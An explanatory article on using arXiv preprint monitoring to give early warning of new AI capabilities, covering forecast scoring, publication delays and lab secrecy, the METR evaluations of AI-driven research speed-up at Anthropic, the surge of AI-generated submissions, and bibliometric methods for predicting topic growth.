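# Early warning of new AI capabilities from preprint archives: what monitoring can and cannot detect

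## What preprint monitoring is and how a warning is scored

Preprint monitoring means watching public archives of research papers for early signs of a scientific or technical advance. The most important archive for artificial intelligence is arXiv, which the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026) reports that arXiv holds more than 3 million submissions and that computer science makes up the largest share of monthly submissions. Anyone can read the papers for free, and arXiv offers bulk downloads, so a computer program can go through all of them.

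A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review. Pennekamp and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints posted between 2008 and 2017 eventually reached a peer-reviewed venue. Ginsparg told Singh (2025) that arXiv's own filter is closer to "career review" than to peer review. A volunteer moderator quickly checks whether the authors know their field's literature and methods, and arXiv posts most papers that pass. A paper's presence on arXiv is therefore weak evidence that its method works.

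AI researchers have strong reasons to post early. For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction. Thirteen mentioned visibility, and nine called preprinting a norm in their community. Several complained that review takes months or, in the worst cases, two years. One doctoral student expected someone else to publish his idea if he waited a year for acceptance, and another recalled two very similar papers posted to arXiv two days apart.

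Many AI papers appear on arXiv well before their conference, though fewer than people in the field tend to believe. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) examined submissions to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main AI conferences. Over 25% were on arXiv before the conference's submission deadline, and over 50% were there before their authors received reviews. Preprints used to be less common, at least across computer science as a whole. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) cites a count from 2017 in which only 23% of papers at top conferences were on arXiv at all. The practice also varies by field. *TopVenues* (2026), a collection of cybersecurity papers, found a matching preprint for 742 of 2,537 recent conference papers (29.2%). Those preprints preceded the conference by a median of 154 days.

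### Topic, technique and capability

Someone who monitors preprints might predict that a topic will grow, meaning that the number or share of papers on it will rise. They might also predict that a technique, such as a new training procedure, will work as its paper describes, or that a capability will emerge, meaning something that an AI system in use can demonstrably do. People easily confuse these predictions because all three came true in the success stories.

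In the history of graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, the technique, the growth of the topic and the work on applications came at different times. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) recounts this history. Researchers found a scalable way of making graphene in 2004. There was hardly any topic then, since the people who would later fill the field were still publishing on graphite, carbon nanotubes and single crystals. Over the next several years, large numbers of them moved to graphene and the topic grew. Research groups around applications such as batteries formed later still.

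A battery maker with a secret recipe could have sold a better cell while the paper counts stayed flat. A rush of papers about a recipe that nobody could reproduce would have raised the counts as fast as a rush about one that worked.

A rush somewhat like this is now visible on arXiv. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an arXiv announcement, reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, against 20,569 two years earlier. The Insider reports that submissions to the artificial intelligence section rose more than sixfold, while those to other sections doubled. Some of this growth is presumably real research that AI tools have made quicker to do. But Gault (2026) reports that arXiv is complaining about thin papers of narrow scope, single studies split into several papers, and dense text written by a language model. The number of working techniques is very unlikely to have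 risen sixfold too. Measuring a topic's share of all papers, rather than its raw count, gives some protection to a detector (any rule or model that turns the publication record into a list of flagged items). This helps when submissions rise evenly across topics, but much less when the rise is mainly in AI.

Which of the three a monitor should care about depends on who will use its warnings. One tradition comes from intelligence work and bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, built its FUSE programme on the hypothesis that emerging technology leaves "discernible traces" in public papers and patents. Its analysts wanted a short list of areas to examine in depth, with supporting evidence, about two to five years ahead. For them a growing topic is already useful, and a wrong entry wastes a few hours of an expert's time.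 The other tradition comes from people worried about AI safety, who read papers and share what they find in newsletters and forums. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, warned in *AI #197* that AI will "gain new capabilities in ways you were not considering in advance", and in the same passage told his readers to upgrade their cryptography. These readers want time to take precautions before a system can do something dangerous. For them a growing topic is at best a clue that such a system is coming, and a missed warning could do far more harm than a false alarm.

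### Hits, false alarms and misses

Scoring a detector requires a list of candidates, a date on which the detector flags some of them, and a rule for deciding later which ones came true. A flagged candidate is a hit, or true positive (TP), if it comes true and a false alarm, or false positive (FP), if it does not. An event the detector failed to flag is a miss, or false negative (FN). In most applications, nearly all candidates belong to none of these groups because the detector did not flag them and they did not come true.

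Precision is the share of alarms that are hits, TP/(TP+FP). Recall is the share of all events that the detector flagged beforehand, TP/(TP+FN). The base rate is the share of all candidates that come true, which is also the expected precision of flagging candidates at random.

A false alarm can come from a counting error rather than a misjudgement of the science. In February 2026 the mathematician Peter Woit counted arXiv papers in theoretical high-energy physics and found 1,137 for January, up from 659 a year earlier. He suspected that AI agents had begun to write them. A commenter pointed out that his search had sorted papers by the date of their latest revision. Woit (2026) reported in a correction in *Looks Like it is Happening…* that, sorted by original submission date, the rise was from 544 to 617. The error probably arose because a revised paper is counted in the month of its latest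 revision instead of the month it was first posted, which always inflates the count for recent months.

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the public appearance of the capability it warned of. The 154 days in *TopVenues* are a head start over a conference, not lead time. If a company releases a system on the day its researchers post the paper, someone who reads the paper that day is five months ahead of the conference but has no lead time. A warning also needs a date by which the capability should appear, because without one the warning can never be counted as a false alarm, and precision is meaningless.

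Much of the difficulty in scoring a warning lies in defining what counts as coming true. A co-author of the 2020 study by Klavans and colleagues had been the founding manager of FUSE, and recalled that the programme's main challenge was to find a defensible way to define and measure performance. The programme tried comparing its rankings with expert opinion and with how often people later used the flagged terms. Small counts could distort growth rates, and results depended on the threshold for "emerging". Klavans and colleagues chose their own definition, which applies to research clusters, or groups of papers that cite one another heavily. A cluster shows exceptional growth if its share of all publications rises by more than 8% a year, measured from its earlier peak to three years after the forecast. This definition is clear and checkable, but it covers only topic growth, so a detector that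 does well on it has not been tested on techniques or capabilities.

For a single overall score Klavans and colleagues borrowed a measure from weather forecasting, the critical success index (CSI):

CSI = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Their benchmark was forecasting major storms three days ahead. They report that, at the state of the art, about one alarm in three is right and about half of the storms that occur are missed. In a season with six storms, a forecaster with that record would catch three, miss three and raise six false alarms. The CSI would be 3/(3+6+3), or 25%. They used the same 25% as the bar for predicting exceptional growth in a research cluster three years ahead.

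A warning can be worth acting on even at 25%, though many readers will find that low for a service people rely on. Boarding up the windows is worthwhile when there is a one-in-three chance of a major storm, because boards cost much less than a roof. Whether a one-in-three warning about an AI capability is worth acting on likewise depends on how the burden of the precaution compares with the harm it could prevent.

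The CSI leaves out the candidates that the detector rightly ignored, and for rare events this is a considerable virtue. If one candidate in a thousand comes true, a detector that never flags anything is correct 99.9% of the time. Its CSI is zero. The weakness of the index is that it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A little algebra turns the formula into

1/CSI = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

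and for the storms this gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, hence 25% again. But a forecaster who catches every storm, with one alarm in four correct, also scores 25%. So does one who is never wrong and catches only a quarter of the storms. An analyst with a small staff might prefer the second of these, and somebody who fears a catastrophe would want the first, so a CSI is hard to interpret unless precision and recall stand next to it.

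### Why rare events make alarms unreliable

This subject is largely about combinations of known techniques. As an illustration, suppose someone monitors 1,000 published techniques and wants to know which pairs will yield something important. There are 499,500 pairs, of which 500 matter, a base rate of about 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that they have a fairly good detector, which catches 80% of the pairs that matter and wrongly flags only 10% of the rest.

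It then produces 400 hits. It also flags 10% of the other 499,000 pairs, which is 49,900 false alarms. The precision is 400/50,300, or about 0.8%. More than 99 alarms in every 100 are false, and at ten minutes each it would take one person about four working years to go through them. In general, with base rate b, recall r and a share f of non-events wrongly flagged,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

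and when b is tiny the second term in the denominator swamps the first.

Better recall would hardly improve precision. A detector that caught all 500 pairs but still wrongly flagged 10% of the non-events would have a precision of 1%. To match the storm forecaster's precision of one in three while still catching 80% of the pairs, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.16% of the non-events. The original detector's flagged list is still about eight times as rich in important pairs as the full list. That may help a researcher choose what to try next, but it is a poor basis for telling a government that something is about to happen.

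"False positive" can refer to two different rates. Klavans and colleagues describe the storm forecaster as having "a 67% false positive", meaning that 67% of its alarms are wrong. The 10% in the example above is the share of non-events that trigger an alarm. A developer can truthfully report a false-positive rate of 10% in this second sense for a detector whose alarms are wrong 99% of the time.

Topic growth is much easier to predict correctly by chance than important pairs, but how much easier depends on which topics count as candidates. In one of the data sets that Klavans and colleagues used, 27,302 research clusters had at least 20 papers in 2013, and 1,177 of these grew exceptionally, a base rate of 4.3%. Those 1,177 made up only about 1.5% of clusters of all sizes. Among the clusters with at least 20 papers whose share of world publications was at its highest yet in 2013, 967 of 5,397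 grew exceptionally, or 17.9%.

This last group amounts to a detector that flags every large cluster at its peak. It would catch 967 of the 1,177, a recall of 82%, and its CSI would be about 17%. The same number of flags placed at random would have a CSI under 4%. A detector that reaches the 25% bar is therefore far better than chance but only moderately better than this simple rule. It seems reasonable to ask for a comparison with such a rule whenever a detector's score is reported.

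*TopVenues* tested whether authors' publication records predict that a preprint will later appear at one of four leading security conferences, not whether its method works. Flagging preprints by authors with three or more earlier papers gave 249 hits from 1,338 alarms, a precision of 18.6% with a recall of 75.5%. Considering only the first author's record raised precision to 26.4% but cut recall to 42%. The CSI was similar for both approaches, at about 18% and 19%, although the second produced less than half as many alarms and roughly 110 fewer hits.

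## What reaches the archive, what comes late and what never appears

A detector can flag only what someone has posted. Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds that a change to the training procedure makes a language model better at mathematics. The company can use the change in its next model straight away, but the change reaches arXiv only if someone writes it up, the company agrees to release the paper, and arXiv accepts it. At a university, the co-authors usually decide among themselves whether to release a paper, and they have strong reasons to hurry. A company may hold the paper for months, cut the details that would let others repeat the work, or decide not to publish at all.

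arXiv used to post most papers within a day or two, but it has become slower. Its help page, *Availability of submissions*, tells authors that moderation may delay a paper. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, says good papers are delayed by days to weeks, according to *AI 灌水稿激增*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. He blames a small number of authors who submit many poor papers.

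A delayed paper also has separate submission and announcement dates. arXiv bases the identifier on the month of announcement, which can be later than the month of submission. Testing a monitor as if it could read every paper on its submission date will credit it with warnings that nobody could have given yet. A delay of a few weeks makes little difference to a forecast three years ahead, but it can eliminate all the lead time when a company releases a system soon after submitting the paper.

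### What laboratories hold back

In March 2023 OpenAI posted its *GPT-4 Technical Report* to arXiv the same week it released the model. OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety. Three years earlier, its paper on GPT-3 had given the number of parameters and the mix of training data. A program that counts papers would have recorded the GPT-4 report as one more paper on large language models. Readers learned how GPT-4 had done on a bar exam and many other tests, but little about how OpenAI had made it beyond an outline that specialists already knew.

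Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reportedly went on to delay whole papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made approval harder to get. One researcher told the newspaper it was now hard to imagine a release like Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design underlying nearly all current language models. The report relies largely on unnamed current and former researchers, and someone close to the laboratory pointed out that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

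An embargo on strategic papers delays only a few of DeepMind's papers, but they are the ones the company expects its rivals to find most useful. Its arXiv output could therefore look healthy while the papers that matter for forecasting arrived six months late. Some withheld methods eventually become public, as the training recipe for reasoning models did when a competitor published its own.

In 2026 companies were fairly open about why they kept some information secret. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, made a related argument in a November statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly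 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what was speeding up Anthropic's research would risk handing out "a roadmap for others to go faster", and so would worsen the risks that worried the outside evaluators the company had invited to study the speed-up. He accepted that secrecy made it harder for others to check the claims.

The safety argument for withholding training methods has some merit, since careless developers can also use a published method. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the secrecy is due to safety concerns, because withholding the method also protects the company's lead.

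### Research that needs no paper

Most of the researchers whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed gave visibility as a reason for posting preprints. An AI system that proposes a change to a training run, writes the code and measures the result has no career that visibility would help. The result can go into an internal document or straight into the next model. Companies kept results to themselves long before AI systems could do this work, but a laboratory can now produce many more results per employee. It has no more people to write them up, and those people have no more reason to do so.

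It is hard to establish how far this has gone, because nearly all the evidence originates with the companies. In the public version of an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

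METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

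Anthropic's staff report much larger gains for themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months before with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.

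Such numbers deserve little weight. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that in its own research, people's answers to such surveys were poorly calibrated. A twelvefold gain for individuals is also hard to reconcile with a company-wide speed-up of about twofold. Staff may overestimate the help they get, or they may be right about the tasks they do with AI while computing power, long training runs and human decisions still limit the pace of the research as a whole.

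The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times (quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, and much less from AI systems working alone.

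According to the Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. thezvi observes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. Including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Not every laboratory appears to have seen the same doubling. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI soon afterwards published richer data than METR had been able to, and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. OpenAI's researchers still found AI assistance valuable, and many employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day.

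If a company improves its models twice as fast as before, a fixed delay in publication hides more progress. A paper held for six months then appears behind the company's best work by what used to be a year of progress.

Combinations of known techniques are especially easy to miss when companies don't publish their results. Every technique may be on arXiv, where a monitor can list it, but a company can try several hundred combinations, find two that work and post nothing. Failed attempts would also help a forecaster by ruling out candidates, but a company has even less reason to publish those.

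### What outsiders get instead

Laboratories publish some information about models whose methods they keep secret, usually in a system card that describes the model's tests and safeguards. The card normally appears with the model, so it gives no early warning of the capabilities it describes, though it may help forecast the next model.

Some system cards include work by outsiders. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had 10 business days to test it remotely on five tasks, under an unpaid agreement. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. According to thezvi, the estimate in the card was a speed-up of at least 1.5.

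The November study was much more thorough. Four METR researchers worked on it for 11 weeks. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for internal models, historical data on the efficiency of its training methods, training compute figures, and internal staff surveys. It also let them interview about 15 key employees, but in a few cases withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR then submitted a full version of about 100 pages.

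Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also cautioned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers of the public version therefore have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

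Some of the redacted material is what a preprint monitor would most have wanted from the study. McCandlish said Anthropic removed "exactly what is driving the speedup", which comes close to describing a list of techniques that work. The public version still provides evidence, which arXiv could not, that stronger models existed before anyone outside could use them. That evidence gives people some time to prepare but doesn't show which new capability to prepare for.

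Since October 2026, METR has also had a more permanent presence at Anthropic. Six of its employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic calls this "employee-like access", and McCandlish stressed that the November study was separate from it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six evaluators can publish without Anthropic's approval. The company may ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

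These terms are considerably better for the public than those of the November study. But preprint monitors try to follow architecture, among other things, so even a generous arrangement of this type may produce good risk reports that describe few techniques. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results.

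Critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic offered one of the November study's co-authors a job during the project, and the co-author declined. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone who receives such an offer to step aside. It takes no money from the laboratories, but has acknowledged that some staff have strong social ties to people who work there. Companies still decide whether to grant access, so a monitor that relies on these evaluators could lose its source at short notice.

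### Too many papers

The archive is filling up with papers of doubtful value, while the most valuable results stay inside companies. The arXiv announcement reports 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a Polish news report, gives 26,646 for September 2025. Submissions therefore grew by about 30% in the first year and 51% in the second. The Insider puts September 2016 at 9,869, so submissions grew by nearly as large a proportion in these two years as in the previous eight.

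Submissions in September 2026 were exceptionally high even for that year. Xataka counts 270,685 submissions from January to September, 30% more than in the same months of 2025. The first eight months averaged about 28,800 each, and September was 40% above that average. Extrapolating from September alone would therefore overstate the trend.

The artificial intelligence section, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026. The total did not quite double, so the other sections must have grown to less than double their size, and The Insider's report that they doubled must be generously rounded up. Raw counts have thus become least reliable in AI, the subject that these monitors watch.

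All these figures count submissions, and arXiv does not post everything it receives. Ginsparg shared data with Singh showing that the rejection rate, once low and stable, had climbed since 2023. He attributed the surge mainly to new submitters and said that long-standing contributors had not changed their habits. A language model can give a newcomer a professional-looking paper and instructions for submitting it within minutes. Moderators used to catch poor work by skimming abstracts, but now a paper can have a reasonable abstract and fluent paragraphs while the steps of the argument are missing. A detector that reads only titles and abstracts also has trouble recognizing such papers.

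A monitor also cannot discard every paper that looks machine-written. RMF24 describes a paper that correctly solved a long-unsolved mathematical problem but that one mathematician still considered basically slapdash. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says he can no longer look through each day's new papers without AI tools to pick out the best. Some of this material is also moving to other sites, such as Hexagon, which collects AI-generated "pre-preprints" that still need checking. A monitor that watches only arXiv may miss a correct result on Hexagon.

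A growing number of papers makes alarms less reliable even if none of the papers are deceptive. Suppose the number of papers worth flagging stays the same while the number of others doubles. A detector that wrongly flags a fixed share of the others will then raise twice as many false alarms. If papers worth flagging are rare, its precision will fall by nearly half.

arXiv has responded with a series of restrictions. On 31 October 2025 it stopped accepting survey articles and position papers in computer science unless the authors could show that a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The Decoder reports that arXiv described a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated, which its volunteer moderators struggled to handle. In January 2026 arXiv stopped treating an institutional email address as a sufficient credential for new submitters. It announced in May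 that it would suspend authors for a year if they posted unchecked output from a language model. The standard, in the words of its scientific director in CERN Courier (2026), is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", for example references to papers that do not exist.

arXiv's latest restriction, in force since 1 October 2026, limits each person to two submissions per calendar month. Since 2024, nobody has been allowed more than three papers under review at once. The Insider reports that arXiv calls the monthly limit temporary and counts rejected papers towards it because they also take up moderators' time. A paper with several authors counts only towards the uploader's limit. Ten colleagues at a laboratory could therefore submit 20 joint papers a month by taking turns, while someone who works alone can submit only two.

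The rules should leave arXiv with fewer worthless papers, but they will also create breaks in monthly counts. A topic with many surveys would have appeared to shrink in November 2025 even if just as many people were working on it, and October 2026 may bring another drop. Anyone who fits a growth curve across these dates needs to allow for the breaks.

The survey rule also delays papers that a monitor might use as signs of a maturing topic. Researchers tend to write surveys once a topic has become too large to follow easily, and position papers to argue about where a field is going. In computer science, both now reach arXiv only after peer review, which can take months or longer.

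Some researchers may stop using the archive to communicate with each other. Kevin Zhou, commenting on Peter Woit's post *Looks Like it is Happening…*, reported that obviously AI-generated papers in his small corner of physics had increased from about one a month to one a week during 2025. He expected people to retreat to private channels such as Slack and Discord, and had met senior colleagues who no longer read arXiv at all. This is one person's impression, but if he is right, the increase in these papers will add to the secrecy, because outsiders will have more trouble finding informal remarks about which methods really work.

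### A surge that came from the search settings

Woit sorted papers by latest revision when he counted them and at first saw a near doubling, which is a warning to anyone who builds a detector. His figures for theoretical high-energy physics cover three periods, each of which can be compared with the same period a year earlier.

| Period | Sorted by latest revision | Sorted by original submission |
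|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 780 to 1,192 (+53%) | 815 to 855 (+5%) |
| January 2026 | 659 to 1,137 (+73%) | 544 to 617 (+13%) |
| 1–15 February 2026 | 333 to 581 (+74%) | 276 to 311 (+13%) |

The gap is so wide because Woit searched in February 2026. Revising a paper moves it to a later month, and authors had had hardly any time to revise papers from the preceding weeks, while revised versions of older papers had already joined the count. Another commenter, Philip Chang, plotted the two counts and found the pattern even clearer in cs.AI, where sorting by latest revision gave consistently lower numbers for past months and a surplus near the present.

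A detector that dates papers by their latest revision would report a surge in AI research every month, and its developer might well believe it because AI research really is growing. Measuring a topic's share of all papers would remove the error only if authors in every field revised their papers equally often and equally soon. It is safer to count papers by the date of their first version and to use the announcement date to determine what a monitor could have known.

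Even the corrected rise of 13% is hard to interpret. AI-written papers may explain part of it, but another commenter on Woit's post pointed out that the number of scientists has also been growing, and that arXiv has changed its endorsement and moderation rules so much that its submission statistics are hard to compare over time.

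## Detecting research topics that are about to grow

Most detectors count how often researchers use a term, or how many papers they publish on a subject, and look for an unusual rise. The best-known way of deciding what is unusual is burst detection, which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg published in 2002. In its simplest form, the method assumes that a term has a normal rate of use, p₀, and a higher burst rate, p₁. For a year in which r of d papers use the term, the evidence for a burst is

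r ln(p₁/p₀) + (d − r) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Starting a burst carries a fixed penalty, so that one year of slightly higher use does not trigger it. Suppose an archive receives 1,000 papers a year for 20 years, a term normally appears in 1% of them, and the burst rate is 2%. With common settings, the penalty is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. A year with 20 papers that use the term scores 3.9 and counts as a burst by itself. A year with 15 scores only 0.4, so it would take eight such years in a row to exceed the penalty.

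Kleinberg's method is good at dating a rise that has already begun, but it doesn't predict what happens next. A forecast also needs some idea of what a topic looks like just before it grows. *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (Ghaemmaghami, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2022) reviewed the field and found no consensus on the signs of emergence. Nearly all researchers include growth and novelty among the signs. Some also require a burst of keyword use, and others add coherence, persistence, scientific impact or ambiguity.

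IARPA's FUSE programme, which ran from 2011 to 2017, was an ambitious attempt to move from detecting bursts to forecasting. *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* describes the existing way of scanning for new technology as slow work by experts, with few checks on bias and little validation against real events. IARPA wanted software that would read the full text of papers and patents in English and at least two other languages, group related documents, and flag the groups that seemed to be emerging.

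Judging whether a nomination was right remained the programme's hardest problem. Its managers also tried measuring the average percentage error of predicted counts and how well a predicted ranking matched the real one. Information from after the forecast date leaked into the teams' training data. Even a sound measure was of little use if analysts could not understand it. According to Klavans and colleagues, the comparison with storm forecasts and the resulting 25% bar for the critical success index (CSI) came from consultations with potential users. The bar is therefore an easily understood convention that was not derived from the value of a correct warning.

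### Forecasting research clusters

Klavans and colleagues forecast the growth of clusters of papers instead of terms. Their algorithm finds these clusters using the citations between tens of millions of papers in Scopus, a commercial publication database. The idea goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought researchers form communities of perhaps a hundred people around a shared problem. One scientist can belong to several communities, so it makes more sense to group papers than people.

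Klavans and colleagues built two maps of science this way. They made the older one from papers published between 1996 and 2012, then added later papers to its 91,726 clusters without redrawing the clusters. They made the newer map, with 104,677 clusters, in 2019. It used citations from as late as 2019 to assign 2014 papers to clusters, so its "forecasts" for 2014 use some information that was not available then. They estimate that new citations would move fewer than 1% of papers to another cluster each year, but they did not measure how much the later citations make the forecasts look more accurate.

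For a forecast made in year F, let T be the target year, three years later, and P the year up to F in which the cluster had its largest share S of all publications. Its annual growth is

(S_T / S_P)^(1/(T − P)) − 1

and the 8% threshold applies to this figure. One cluster in the study peaked in 2012, dipped until 2014, and then grew by 14.8% a year to 2017. Measured from the peak, it grew by only 6.3% a year, so it does not qualify. The rule prevents a cluster from counting as a success merely because it recovered from a bad patch.

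The 8% threshold comes from business portfolio analysis, where consultants have long treated 10% annual growth as the mark of a promising market. Publications as a whole grow by about 2% a year, so 8% growth in share means about 10% growth in papers. This is a fairly modest standard for "exceptional", since a cluster at its peak with 100 papers in 2014 would have needed only about 134 in 2017 to meet it.

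Of ten indicators, Klavans and colleagues kept four. "Stage" is 1/(F − P + 1), which equals 1 for a cluster at its peak and shrinks with every year since. Paper vitality is the average of 1/(age + 1) over the cluster's papers from about the last ten years, so it is high when most of them are new. A third indicator measures whether the cluster's papers have begun to cite more recent work than they used to, and the last counts papers in 250 leading journals. After putting all four on a common scale, they fitted this formula:

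score = 0.473 × paper vitality + 0.292 × stage + 0.113 × papers in leading journals + 0.100 × shift to newer references

The formula gives the most weight to two indicators of recent growth. In effect, it predicts that young, growing clusters will keep growing. It doesn't use what the papers report, so a cluster of successful experiments and a cluster of failed ones would get the same score if their dates, references and journals matched.

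The researchers then flagged the highest-scoring clusters, choosing 1.5 times as many as later grew exceptionally. Precision therefore equals recall divided by 1.5, and a 25% CSI means catching half of the events. A real forecaster would have to guess how many clusters were going to grow exceptionally, but this is probably a small handicap, since the proportion of large clusters that do so changes little from year to year.

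The method met the 25% threshold in six of nine broad fields, but only for clusters with at least 20 papers in the forecast year. With smaller clusters included, neither map reached 25% overall in any year. Leaving out small clusters is reasonable because one with five papers needs only seven papers three years later to count as exceptional, and the people who use such forecasts told the researchers they had no interest in clusters that small. But a new technique usually starts with a handful of papers, so the method discards the candidates that could have given the earliest warnings.

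Computing was among the more predictable fields. On the older map, 172 of 3,261 large computing clusters grew exceptionally after 2014, and the method had a precision of 43%, a recall of 65% and a CSI of about 35%. It did better in the discipline that covers computer vision and language, where 43 of 522 clusters grew exceptionally. The method flagged 65 clusters there, including 33 of those 43, for a recall of 77% and a CSI of 44%, well above the bar.

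According to the study's abstract, ten of 11 computing disciplines met the bar, but that figure comes from the newer map. On the older map, which did not use later citations to place papers from 2014, nine did. A few disciplines passed on very small numbers. In nonlinear dynamics, for example, only five clusters grew exceptionally, and the discipline passed with three hits.

Klavans and colleagues also fitted their weights to what happened after 2013 and 2014, including the outcomes used to calculate these scores. With four weights and about 160,000 cases, there is little room for overfitting, so I would not expect much lower scores if the same formula were used to forecast a similar period before the outcomes were known. But the score can be lower in other periods. On the older map, it fell below 25% for the forecast years 2010 to 2012, and the researchers could not say why.

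### What the forecasts for 2014 and 2018 contained

The ten highest-scoring computing clusters for 2014 on the older map covered software-defined networks, direct communication between devices, mobile malware, detecting events on Twitter, nature-inspired optimisation, computation offloading, appliance load monitoring, the energy efficiency of cellular networks, wireless charging of electric vehicles, and the internet of things. Eight grew exceptionally by 2017, at rates from 9.3% a year for Twitter event detection to 54.8% for the internet of things. Appliance load monitoring grew by 4.4%, and cellular energy efficiency shrank by 1%.

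This is an impressive record for predicting topic growth. However, the top ten topics include mobile networks but few that have much to do with AI, and none is about deep learning, which was already transforming image and speech recognition. Deep learning clusters may well have ranked lower, since the method flagged 65 clusters in vision and language alone, but an analyst who read only the top ten would have missed them.

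On the newer map, only six of the top ten for 2014 grew exceptionally, even though that map drew on later citations. Two of the four false alarms were clusters without a clear theme. The maps also give different growth rates for topics that appear on both lists. Software-defined networks grew by 45.9% a year on the older map and 24.7% on the newer one, while device-to-device communication grew by 27.8% and 14%. The algorithms presumably drew the boundaries of these clusters differently, so a topic's growth rate depends partly on the clustering.

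Klavans and colleagues published a list of topics for 2018 in the discipline that covers AI applications, to be scored on their growth up to 2021. The topics were generative adversarial networks (a way of generating images), intelligent fault diagnosis, convolutional neural networks, semantic image segmentation, deep computational models, image captioning, hate speech detection, ReLU networks, few-shot learning and word embeddings. Several were already very large. In 2018, the cluster on convolutional networks had 4,238 papers, and the one on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, had 1,831.

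The transformer had been public since 2017, and OpenAI posted its first GPT model in June 2018. Neither transformers nor pre-trained language models appear by name on the forecast's list. Papers about them may have been in the word-embedding cluster, because they built on and cited that work. If so, the forecast identified the right area of research. But few people who read in 2018 that word-embedding research would grow could have inferred that a system like GPT-3 was two years away.

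### The Map of Science

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, then adopted the method. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) applied it to 104.9 million papers from four databases, one of them Chinese. They kept the four weights from the Scopus study, but the weight that had applied to a shift to newer references now applied to how recently other papers had cited the cluster.

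Rahkovsky and colleagues compared forecasts for three past periods with what happened and found an average CSI of 17%, lower than before. They attributed the drop to the merged data, where the databases have fewer citation links between them and the clusters are less distinct. For AI clusters the average was 19%, but scores ranged from 8% to 43%. The clustering algorithm involves chance, and each run produced a somewhat different set of AI clusters, so a single run could have made the detector look either useless or excellent.

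Their forecast ran from May 2020 to May 2023. They took the data in October but started the forecast in May because they allowed 150 days for new papers to appear in the databases. They expected extreme growth in 161 of 600 AI clusters, or 27%, compared with 3.6% of all large clusters. The top five in language research were natural language inference, text completion, neural conversation models, cross-lingual word embeddings and hate speech detection. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, within the forecast period, so neural conversation models look like a striking choice in hindsight. But in 2020 a reader would have had little reason to single them out from the other four, or from the remaining 156 clusters.

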